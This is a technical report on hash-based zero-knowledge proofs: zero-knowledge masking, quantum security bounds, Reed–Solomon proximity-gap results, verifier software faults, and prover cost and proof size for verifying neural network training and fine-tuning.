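The prover and verifier only have to agree on public parameters, such as the hash function, the field and the rate. This transparency was a central aim of the original STARK design in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2018).

The construction above is not zero-knowledge, however. Each query reveals an entry of the encoded trace, which depends on the private data. The standard remedy is to add a random multiple of a polynomial that is zero on the trace points:

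f(x) + r(x⁴ − 1).

At 1, 4, 16 and 13, x⁴ equals 1, so the trace doesn't change. At x = 3, x⁴ is 13, and the entry becomes 9 + 12r. Since r is random, the entry is equally likely to be any number. A single random number can hide only one entry, so in practice r is a random polynomial with at least one coefficient for each value the proof reveals.

FRI needs a second mask because each folding step halves the randomness along with the data, until the later tables can expose the folded witness (Haböck and Kindi, 2024, *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*). The prover prevents this by adding another random polynomial before the first fold. Haböck and Kindi also found gaps in how Plonky2, RISC Zero and Triton VM handled zero knowledge, all since fixed. By their formula, adding zero knowledge properly takes about 7% more arithmetic for a trace with 2²⁰ rows.

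The Merkle tree can leak data too. Each path includes the hash of a neighbouring leaf that the prover hasn't opened. If that leaf holds one 31-bit number, it has only about two billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can find the right one by hashing them all in about a tenth of a second. The prover can prevent this by salting each leaf.

Some deployed systems leave out zero knowledge. Succinct warns that individual STARK proofs in its zkVM, SP1, are not zero-knowledge. SP1 can compress them into a final Groth16 or PlonK proof that is zero-knowledge, but that proof relies on elliptic curves. The STARK proofs are not purely hash-based either, because the current version of SP1 relies on the hardness of elliptic-curve discrete logarithms to check the program's memory.

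RISC Zero's zkVM is designed to hide all private inputs, but the company's *Cryptographic Security Model* says it has no written proof of this and urges users with critical privacy needs to be careful. Proofs that skip the zkVM's recursion step also leak information about how long the program ran, which for a training proof could reveal something about the model's size.

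## How secure hash-based proofs are against quantum attackers

Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to hash-based proofs, but they can fail in other ways. The argument that they resist quantum attackers assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function, that the interactive proof is sound, that the Fiat–Shamir transform preserves that soundness even if the attacker can query the hash function in quantum superposition, and that the code matches the design. A theorem supports the assumption about quantum queries, and most of the problems so far have come from false conjectures about error-correcting codes and mistakes in software.

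### The 2019 theorem

Cryptographers long believed that hash-based proofs would resist quantum attackers, but *Succinct Arguments in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner, 2019) pointed out that no formal evidence supported this belief. The usual security proof keeps a list of everything the cheater hashes. A cheater can't make a useful Merkle root without hashing the leaves, so the list shows which table they have committed to. The proof then calculates how likely random challenges are to reveal that the table is invalid. However, a quantum attacker can hash many inputs in superposition, and reading those inputs to list them would disturb the attack. The 2019 paper solves this by recording the queries in a way that barely affects the attacker.

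The theorem covers two constructions. In Micali's, the prover writes one long proof, commits to it with a Merkle tree and hashes the root to choose which entries to open. In the BCS construction, named after Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, the prover commits to several tables in turn and hashes after each one to get the next challenge. STARKs and other FRI-based proofs are of the BCS type. In both cases, a quantum attacker who evaluates the hash function t times succeeds with probability of order

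t²ε + t³/2ᵇ,

where b is the length of the hash output in bits and ε is the chance that a cheater survives the interactive proof's random challenges. For an ordinary attacker, the expression is tε + t²/2ᵇ. The first term comes from retrying until the challenges happen to be favourable, which Grover's algorithm speeds up. The second comes from searching for a collision, which would let the attacker change a committed table. The bound is tight up to small factors.

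The theorem counts only the attacker's hash evaluations. It allows unlimited other computation, so it doesn't depend on any problem being hard. For BCS proofs, though, ε has to be the *round-by-round* soundness error, which is the highest probability, in any one round, that the random challenge lets a cheater escape when they would otherwise be caught. Suppose a protocol has 100 rounds and a cheater survives each with probability 1/2. Against a live auditor, they survive all 100 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Offline, they can retry each round until they survive it, which takes only about 200 hashes in total. The round-by-round error here is 1/2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any security.

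### What a given attack budget requires

Suppose an auditor wants a forgery to succeed with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If each term gets half of that, and constant factors are ignored, the bound requires the following:

| Hash evaluations by the attacker | Largest acceptable ε | Shortest acceptable hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹²¹ | 171 bits |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 213 bits |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2⁻¹⁸¹ | 261 bits |
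| 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻²²¹ | 321 bits |

A 256-bit hash is enough against a quantum attacker who makes 2⁶⁴ hash evaluations, but falls just short against one who makes 2⁸⁰. The soundness error is the bigger problem. Many systems aim for 100 bits of soundness, or ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a quantum attacker could expect to forge such a proof after about 2⁵⁰ evaluations.

Grover's algorithm is less of a threat than it sounds because its steps have to run one after another, and a million machines finish only a thousand times faster than one. At one step per microsecond, a search of 2⁵⁰ steps would take one machine 36 years and a million machines 13 days. But a microsecond is very optimistic for the attacker, since each step evaluates the whole hash function, which takes thousands of sequential operations. At one step per millisecond, even a million machines would need 36 years. The attacker would also have to repeat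 the search for every forged proof, unlike someone who has a KZG setup secret.

A developer who wants a larger margin can open more entries, but that isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example with Starknet's challenges, the error stays at about 2⁻¹⁰⁴ however many entries the verifier checks. To get below 2⁻¹⁸¹, each challenge would need at least seven 31-bit numbers instead of four.

### Later theorems and live auditors

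An AI developer chooses part of the statement, such as the Merkle root of its dataset, and can evaluate the hash function as often as it likes while choosing. Earlier theorems about quantum attackers assumed that the statement was fixed in advance. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for a broader family of hash-based proofs, including ones that leave part of a claim for a later proof to check. It also shows that designers need to analyse only the ordinary round-by-round error, because security against quantum attackers follows from it.

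If the auditor sends her challenges live, she doesn't need to assume that the hash function is random, only that it is *collapsing*. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proved this for Kilian's protocol, the interactive ancestor of Micali's construction, and *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2025) proved it for an interactive form of BCS. Collapsing roughly means that an attacker holding a superposition of inputs with the same hash can't tell whether someone has measured which input it is. The security proof needs this property because it runs the cheater several times and measures the answers, and those measurements could otherwise ruin a quantum cheater's state.

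If the auditor issues challenges live, each attempt to cheat requires a new exchange with the auditor. The attacker therefore can't use Grover's algorithm to search over attempts, and a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ may be low enough. However, outsiders have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

### How much each query proves

The soundness of the interactive proof depends on mathematical claims about codes, so a quantum computer gives a cheater no advantage here. If those claims turned out to be wrong, an ordinary computer might be enough for an attack.

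When the verifier checks a random position in FRI, she misses the problem with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction of positions in which the cheater's table differs from the nearest valid one. The larger δ is, the more likely she is to catch the cheater. But FRI also folds the table, combining two halves, f and g, into f + zg for a random number z, and a cheater might be able to fold a bad table into a good one. A *proximity gap* guarantees that if f and g are far from the code (the set of valid tables), f + zg is far from it too, except for a few values of z.

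Mathematicians have proved such gaps up to the *Johnson bound*, δ = 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the rate of the code. An older conjecture extended them almost to *capacity*, δ = 1 − ρ. At rate 1/4, a query under the Johnson bound fails to detect cheating with probability 1/2, so each query adds one bit of security and a proof with 100 bits needs 100 queries. Under the conjecture, that probability falls to 1/4, so each query adds two bits and 50 queries are enough. The table also includes *unique decoding*, the most cautious setting, in which δ is so small that at most one codeword can be that close.

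| Rate | Queries for 100 bits, unique decoding | Johnson bound | Older conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 241 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 148 | 100 | 50 |
| 1/8 | 121 | 67 | 34 |
| 1/16 | 110 | 50 | 25 |

SP1 Turbo's rule of 100 queries at rate 1/2 follows the last column. Under the Johnson bound, those queries give only 50 bits of security, so the theorem doesn't rule out forging such a proof in 2⁵⁰ steps. This doesn't mean that anyone knows how to do so.

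The proven figures are slightly worse in practice because the theorems need some distance from the Johnson bound. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate-1/4 example in which a query misses with probability 0.55. Each query is therefore worth 0.86 bits, and 160 queries give 138 bits.

Security also depends on how many values of z are unlucky. In *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2025), Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues reduced the proven limit on this number near the Johnson bound from the order of n² to the order of n, where n is the length of the table. With n = 2²⁰ and 2¹²⁸ possible values of z, n unlucky values still leave an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues multiply g by α + βx instead of z, with α and β random, which reduces the error to about 2⁻¹²². In their example with 160 queries, 128-bit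 security then needs a 136-bit field instead of the usual method's 160 bits, and the prover's response shrinks from 80 to 68 KiB.

### The conjectures since late 2025

In November 2025, several papers showed within about a week that the older conjecture was false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted the versions that designers had relied on for FRI, STIR and WHIR, and proposed weaker replacements. The practical effect was modest. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to the nearest parameters nobody has refuted makes proofs up to 2–3% larger, and moving to proven parameters about doubles their size. The prover's work hardly changes in either case, because it depends mainly on the code's rate.

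*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simple counterexample over multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, the kind of evaluation points used in the STARK example above. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) expanded a sketch by two of those three researchers into a detailed proof. The failure occurs within a distance of order 1/log n from capacity, which left the question open for most of the region between there and the Johnson bound.

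Much of that region has since turned out to be safe, at least in theory. The Ethereum Foundation had offered a prize for settling the question, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) had set out the problems. In July, *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) took a first small step past the Johnson bound with an error below 2⁻¹²⁸. In September, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that over prime fields, at any fixed distance from capacity, only polynomially many valid tables can be close to a given one. The team developed the proof from an idea in an online challenge entry, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended the method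 to proximity gaps, also with AI assistance. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) explains both proofs more readably.

Designers can't use these results yet. Jeronimo's theorem allows up to nᶜ unlucky values of z, where c depends on the distance from capacity, and gives no practical value for c. With n = 2²¹ and Starknet's q = 2¹²⁴ possible challenges, the theorem guarantees nothing if c is 6 or more, since n⁶ is 2¹²⁶. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues cite a more modest extension past the Johnson bound, by Dao, Kominers and Thaler. Its error is of order n²/q, which is 2⁻⁸² for the same n and q, before constant factors.

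The good news also doesn't extend to all fields. Some newer provers use binary fields, where addition is XOR, which computers perform very quickly. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) shows that for certain binary-field codes of rate 1/4, the number of nearby valid tables grows faster than any polynomial just past the Johnson bound. One bit per query is probably close to the most anyone can prove for those codes. A designer could also switch to folded Reed–Solomon codes, a variant that groups several entries into one symbol. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves proximity gaps up to capacity for these codes.

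Deployed systems have mostly responded by changing their targets. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) says that they aim for 128 bits but fully reach that level only if the conjectures hold. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation accepts 100 bits for now and wants 128 *provable* bits, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes, by the end of 2026. By the 2019 bound, even 128 provable bits correspond to only about 2⁶⁴ hash evaluations by a quantum attacker. An auditor of AI training can accept proofs twice as long, so she has little reason to rely on conjectures.

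### Hash functions that are easy to prove

The quantum theorem assumes a random hash function, which real hash functions only approximate. Xia and colleagues name two common choices: BLAKE3, which scrambles bits, and Poseidon2, which does arithmetic in the proof's own field. Each round of a Poseidon-family function adds constants to the numbers, raises some of them to a small power such as the fifth or seventh, and mixes them all with a fixed matrix. A prover can express these steps in few equations, which helps when one proof has to check another's Merkle paths.

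An attacker can search for a Poseidon input with a particular property by solving a system of polynomial equations, and only the number of rounds makes that system too hard to solve. In 2022, Bariant, Bouvier, Leurent and Perrin solved several public challenges on versions of Poseidon and similar hash functions with fewer rounds than the real ones. Their attacks don't break the full versions, but designers choose how many extra rounds to add by guessing how much such methods will improve, and Poseidon dates only from 2019. If someone found an easy way to produce collisions, proofs built on Poseidon would be as insecure as elliptic-curve proofs are against Shor's algorithm, and the attack might not need a quantum computer. Developers who don't need to check proofs inside other proofs can avoid this risk by using an older function such as SHA-256.

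A second problem affects even a flawless hash function, because anyone can write the function as a short program. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer. For any hash function, the paper shows how to construct a computation for which a cheater can prove a false output. The computation includes the hash function itself, so it can compute the supposedly unpredictable challenges. The paper also shows how to rewrite any computation so that it gives the same results but lets a cheater "prove" any output, so testing a program's outputs doesn't show whether it has been rewritten this way.

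The attack works only if the cheater chooses how to write the computation. An auditor can prevent that by requiring a fixed checking program, as in Peigné and colleagues' plan, but the program shouldn't let the developer's private specification describe arbitrary computations.

### Faults in the software

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems, Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64, accepted proofs of false statements. Expander is also one of the neural network provers that Xia and colleagues measured. All six had the same kind of fault. The software omitted some of the values that the verifier relies on from the hash that produces the challenges, so a cheater could choose those values after seeing the challenges. The fault does not depend on the type of commitment, so hash-based systems are as exposed to it as any others.

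The developers made the fixes between October 2025 and March 2026, and each took only a line or two. OtterSec traces the fault partly to research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and don't list what to hash. Developers also build these systems from modules, and those working on one module may assume that another handles the hashing. Ordinary tests rarely catch the fault because they run an honest prover.

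In June 2026, the same kind of fault appeared in stwo-cairo, the hash-based system that secures Starknet and about $400 million of its users' assets. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how an AI auditor from the company Axiom found the fault and confirmed it by forging a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. Axiom reported the fault on 5 June, and StarkWare, the company behind the system, fixed it soon afterwards. The security firm zkSecurity had audited the code in July 2025, but developers introduced the fault about eleven months later, while reorganising the code.

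Starknet's users were safe because only authorised provers can submit proofs, so an outsider couldn't have used the fault. That protection doesn't work for AI training, where the prover is the developer whose claims the auditor wants to check. The auditor should choose an exact version of the verifier beforehand and have experts examine it. If someone finds a fault like these years later, the corrected verifier will compute different challenges and reject the old proofs, including the honest ones, so the developer should keep its witness to make new proofs.

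## Prover cost and proof size for neural network training

Proving that a training step happened as stated takes at least about a hundred times as much computation as the step itself, and often far more. This overhead depends more on the arithmetic than on the choice between elliptic curves and hashes. Both the size of the field and whether the proof covers integers or the floating-point numbers that GPUs normally use affect it.

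### Where the prover's time goes

Most of the work in an elliptic-curve commitment is *multi-scalar multiplication*, which means multiplying public curve points by 256-bit numbers and adding the results. A 32-bit processor has to split each number into eight pieces, so multiplying two of them takes up to 64 small multiplications, and adding two curve points takes several of these large products. Most hash-based provers use 31-bit numbers, so a product takes one small multiplication and a quick reduction. Encoding and hashing a large table is still a lot of work. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes of data, and prove one of its values.

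Both kinds of prover also have to run sumchecks, which pass over a table again and again and halve it each time, and lookups for functions such as exponentials. Suppose a lookup table contains 2, 3, 5 and 8, where each number stands for one valid input-output pair, and the prover used 3, 8, 3 and 3. It commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs: 0, 3, 0 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random number, say 1, and both sides add it to every value and sum the reciprocals:

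1/4 + 1/9 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0/3 + 3/4 + 0/6 + 1/9.

If the prover had used 7, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/8 and the two sides would almost certainly differ. The prover has to do a lookup for every value that goes through a non-linear function. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model calculates about 4.3 billion attention scores in one forward pass over 2,048 tokens. *VeriLoRA*, a prover for fine-tuning, splits each score into five pieces and looks up every piece in a table with 65,536 entries.

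The witness also takes a lot of memory. Those attention scores alone would fill 137 gigabytes as 256-bit numbers, compared with 17 gigabytes as 31-bit numbers. VeriLoRA allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory to prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights take about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form. The prover can run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

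To find out which of these costs dominates, Xia and colleagues ran six public provers on servers with A100 GPUs in 2026. They fixed the version of each program, added timers where necessary and sorted the measured time into eight categories. They generally ran each test once as a warm-up and three more times for the measurement, though some of the longest tests ran only once. The answer differs from prover to prover:

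| Prover and task | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | Calculating the witness | 44% |
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning step at 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 47% |
| ZKTorch, part of a network | Making commitments | 56% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumchecks | 80–85% |

The balance also shifts with input length. VeriLoRA takes about 11.5 seconds to open its commitments to the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, whether the input has 64 tokens or 2,048, because the weights are the same. Over that range, the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rises from 6 seconds to 55.

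A proof can fail because the prover runs out of memory. Proving the same fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens doesn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU, but takes 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of system RAM for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters and an input of 1,024 tokens.

Because proving time is spread over several operations, speeding up one of them speeds up the whole proof by less than the advertised amount. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a GPU prover that makes sumchecks eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Special hardware for hash-based commitments made the commitment proof up to 65 times faster, but a complete proof less than four times faster. Xia and colleagues also tried to speed up zkLLM with four software changes, which reduced the time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

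### One transformer block with three commitment schemes

Expander is the best available test of the two families on the same task, because its user can change the commitment scheme and leave the rest of the prover in place. Xia and colleagues used it to prove one transformer block on an ordinary processor:

| Commitment | Field | Proof size | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
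| Hyrax | 254 bits | 0.96 MB | 13.5 s | 5.8 s |
| KZG | 254 bits | 0.90 MB | 14.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Orion (hash-based) | 31 bits | 6.56 MB | 9.3 s | 2.4 s |

The hash-based proof is about seven times larger, but proving takes a third less time and verification takes less than half as long. The two systems also use different finite fields, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the hash-based commitment scheme.

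Making and opening commitments took at most 5.5% of the proving time under any of the three schemes. Even if the switch to Orion had eliminated the time spent on elliptic-curve commitments, it would have saved less than 0.8 seconds. The actual saving was 4.2 to 4.9 seconds, so most of it must come from doing the sumchecks with smaller numbers. Elliptic-curve provers can't easily do the same, because their commitments tie them to a large field. Testing a hash-based scheme such as Brakedown over the 254-bit field would separate the effect of the commitment scheme from that of the field size.

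The 192-byte proofs of Groth16 are a poor guide to the size of the proofs that current neural network provers produce. In the KZG result, the whole proof takes 0.90 MB, although a KZG opening needs only a few dozen curve points even for polynomials in many variables. Nearly all of the proof must be sumcheck messages and other data that the commitment scheme doesn't shrink. DeepProve, which uses HyperKZG, produces proofs of 13 to 19 MB. These are larger than Expander's hash-based proof, but they cover a whole model rather than one block.

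Xia and colleagues used only one block because there was no open-source hash-based prover for whole language models. A company called Attestable may have a hash-based one, and reports proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. That speed would be about 20 times that of zkLLM per token, on a model more than twice as large. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had named no proof system and released nothing that outsiders could run as of 12 August 2026, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the prover is hash-based.

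### Integers and floating-point numbers

Neural network provers use *fixed-point* numbers, which are fractions stored as integers with a fixed scale. *zkDL*, an early prover for training, multiplies every value by 2¹⁶ and rounds, so 0.75 becomes 49,152. The product of two such numbers has a scale of 2³², so the prover has to divide by 2¹⁶, round again and prove that it rounded correctly.

The smallest positive number in this format is about 0.000015, so a gradient of 0.000004 rounds to zero and its weight doesn't change. BF16, the 16-bit floating-point format common in AI training, can store 0.000004 because each number has its own exponent, though it keeps only two or three significant digits. GPUs typically multiply BF16 numbers and add the products in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

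The difference between integer and floating-point results may be small for a single forward pass. Xia and colleagues cite results showing that 12-bit integers closely preserve the outputs of small language models. In training, each step starts from the previous step's result, so two runs that round differently can diverge. Peigné and colleagues accept the difference for inference, but not for a proof of how training produced the weights.

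However, proving the actual floating-point operations takes much more work. One of the large matrix products in Llama 3.1 405B multiplies a table of 2,048 × 16,384 numbers by one of 16,384 × 16,384. With exact integers, the work in a sumcheck is proportional to the size of the tables, which have about 340 million entries including the result. With floating-point numbers, the prover has to account for each of the 550 billion multiplications, because each addition rounds. Peigné and colleagues count about 90 *constraints*, or equations that the prover must satisfy, for one multiplication and addition. Roughly half are for multiplying the numbers, and the rest are for aligning exponents, adding and rounding. The whole product would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints.

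Giving the floating-point numbers the same scale turns them into exact integers, but these integers are far too long for a 31-bit field. Peigné and colleagues estimate that each operation would take about 121 times as much work, and the prover would still have to show that the GPU rounded each result correctly. A sumcheck that tolerates small errors might reduce the prover's work by a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody has worked out how to tell harmless rounding from small-scale cheating.

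A developer could avoid this problem by training with 8-bit integers and adding the products in 32-bit integers, which current GPUs support. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the fast checks would work on the actual run. According to Peigné and colleagues, no frontier model uses this method for all of its pre-training.

### zkDL and its three proving times

zkDL is the work of Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, who trained a simple network with eight hidden layers and about 10 million parameters to classify small images. Each step used a batch of 64 images, and an A100 GPU generated the proofs with Hyrax commitments on the BLS12-381 curve.

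The network's non-linear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For each ReLU input, the prover commits to the number's absolute value and sign, which together determine ReLU's output and its effect on the backward pass. With these commitments, the proofs for different layers don't have to follow the order of the computation, so the prover can stack matrix products of the same shape, even from different training steps, and prove them with a single sumcheck.

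Published descriptions disagree about how long this takes. The paper's abstract gives less than a second per update, while Haochen Sun's project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute. The detailed results explain the difference:

| What the prover combines | Proving time per step | Commitments and proof per step | Verification time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
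| All layers of one step | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 steps | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |

The minute probably refers to the 49 seconds without stacking, and the figure of less than a second is an average over at least 16 steps. A developer who needs a proof for one particular step has to wait 6.2 seconds. According to the VeriLoRA paper, zkDL proves a whole epoch (one pass through the training data) in under a minute, which can't be right for this network. An epoch of 50,000 training images takes 782 steps at 64 images per step, so even at 0.85 seconds per step the proofs would take 11 minutes.

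Stacking mainly keeps the GPU busy and doesn't reduce the arithmetic much. Proving time stops improving at 16 steps because the GPU runs out of memory. Verification is also slow for a succinct proof, taking more than three minutes for 1,024 steps. Sun later gave up the project. He writes on the project page that overcoming the remaining overhead compared with 16-bit floating-point arithmetic would take revolutionary advances in cryptography.

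### Fine-tuning language models

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small adapter. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update. With one training example per step and one 80 GB A100 GPU, proving a step takes 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest. Verification takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Before the first step, the prover must also commit to the original weights, which takes 156 to 554 seconds and produces 136 to 233 MB of commitments.

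Liao and colleagues say that proving a training step is about a thousand times slower than running it without a proof, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds against 0.89, give a factor of 137. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, and they report a factor of 11,100. That would mean the step without a proof took 23 milliseconds, but an A100 needs about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, even at its theoretical peak speed. Their comparison must therefore leave out part of the step. A complete step would take at least 180 milliseconds, so the true factor for this model is at most about 1,400, and "about a thousand" is a fair round number.

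Proving a small fine-tuning run is affordable even if it costs a thousand times as much as the training. Proving 10,000 steps for the largest model would take 29 days on one A100, which costs about $1,400 at $2 per hour. Pre-training is far too expensive to prove at the same ratio, because the proof for a $100 million run would cost $100 billion.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much faster proofs for LoRA, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with 2,048 tokens, on a server with two to four GPUs. Its method combines the proofs of all steps into a final proof of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Training with fixed-point numbers and approximated functions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2–3%.

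These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because, as Xia and colleagues note, the paper doesn't report the size of the model. The model was probably small. The paper reports a few million constraints per step, but in a model 4,096 numbers wide, which is typical at 7 billion parameters, the input to a single layer contains 8 million numbers. The paper also describes two backends, one using elliptic curves over a 255-bit field and one in the style of STARKs, but its headline figures don't separate the two, so we can't tell which is faster.

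zkLLM proves only the forward pass. Its developers reported 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, and a proof of less than 200 kB. Xia and colleagues measured 48 seconds for one layer of a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which would come to 25 minutes for all 32 layers. They used a different version of the GPU and a revised version of the code, which had a serious gap: it didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a proof still passed after they had changed the weights.

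### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

zkDL and Kaizen have both produced zero-knowledge proofs of *backpropagation*, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass, for models with a million parameters or more. zkDL did this for 10 million parameters in 2023, and Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step. These results contradict a statement by Peigné and colleagues that nobody has demonstrated such a proof at this scale.

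The claim is true only in the narrower version in their list of open problems, which is limited to full language models in floating-point arithmetic. VeriLoRA proves a backward pass through a large language model, but it uses fixed-point numbers and doesn't calculate gradients for the original weights. The planned proof for a million-parameter transformer would therefore be new because it uses floating-point arithmetic, even though zkDL's network was larger.

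### Seven hours for 2,048 tokens

Peigné and colleagues estimate what their floating-point method would cost for Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer has three large feed-forward matrices. For each of them, the prover checks 4,605 random entries in the forward product and in each of the two backward products. An entry takes 16,384 multiplications in the forward product, and 53,248 and 2,048 in the backward ones, for a total of 71,680. The cost per matrix is therefore

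4,605 × 71,680 × 90 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ constraints.

Attention and the smaller matrices bring the total for a layer to 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints, and all 126 layers come to 2.6 × 10¹³. If one GPU can prove a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs can prove about a billion, and the proof takes 26,000 seconds, or about seven hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14,000, the figure given earlier.

The assumed speed of a million constraints per second has not been measured for this kind of program and, according to the paper, may be optimistic. The true number of constraints could also be anywhere from 50 to 150 instead of 90. With 150 constraints and half the assumed speed, the proof would take a day.

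The calculation covers only 2,048 tokens, although the paper calls this a full-step proof. A real training step processes many batches of this size, called *microbatches*, in parallel and adds up their gradients. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations processes about 16 trillion tokens. If the run has 100,000 steps, each step contains about 76,000 microbatches. The $14,000 therefore pays for checking only one microbatch, which the auditor has to pick at random, as she does the step and the entries.

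An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic speed, could train on one microbatch in about 12 seconds. The proof takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, or two million times as long, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. Checking every multiplication would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, or seven years on the same 1,024 GPUs. (The paper gives a total about 25 times higher, which doesn't fit its own figures for the individual matrices.)

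### When megabytes matter

| System | What it proves | Commitment | Data for the auditor | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update, 10 million parameters (average over 1,024) | Hyrax | 9 kB | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 3–13 billion parameters | Hyrax | 136–233 MB of weight commitments, sent once | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step, unknown model size | Both kinds | 4–6 MB for the whole run | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |
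| DeepProve | Forward pass, 0.27 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | HyperKZG | 19 MB | 1,278 s | 5 s |
| Expander | One transformer block | Hyrax or KZG | 0.90–0.96 MB | 13.5–14.2 s | 5.8–6.1 s |
| Expander | One transformer block | Orion | 6.56 MB | 9.3 s | 2.4 s |

The systems prove different things on different hardware, so only the two Expander rows allow a direct comparison.

For a model with 32 blocks like the one in the Expander test, hash-based proofs of all the blocks take about 210 MB, compared with 30 MB for elliptic-curve proofs. An auditor who collects the hash-based proofs for 1,000 steps needs 210 GB of storage. That is about a quarter of the size of one copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, and the developer has to keep many such copies anyway. The shorter verification time of hash-based proofs matters more to the auditor than the smaller size of elliptic-curve proofs. Checking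 all 32 blocks in each of 100,000 steps on one machine would take 89 days with Orion and more than 200 with Hyrax or KZG.

Proof size could matter more if a treaty allowed a data centre only a slow, closely monitored connection to the outside. At 10 kilobits per second, a 6.56 MB proof would take almost an hour and a half to send, while a 192-byte Groth16 proof would take less than a fifth of a second.

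## Wrapping a hash-based proof inside a pairing-based one

Hash-based provers are usually faster, while pairing-based proofs can be much smaller. Many zkVMs combine the two by proving the computation with hashes, then making a small pairing-based proof that the hash-based proof passes its check. This second step, called *wrapping*, makes the result small enough for a blockchain, but a quantum computer could forge the final proof even though the computation was proved with hashes.

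### From many proofs to one

A long program produces a trace too large for the prover's memory, so the prover cuts the execution into segments and proves each one separately. According to Babbush and colleagues, SP1's segments contain about 2²² (four million) processor instructions, so a run of four billion instructions produces about 1,000 proofs. Their total size grows with the length of the run. eid-privacy's *SP1* lists a proof size of about 9 MB for a program that checks one digital signature, though this is probably the size before any compression.

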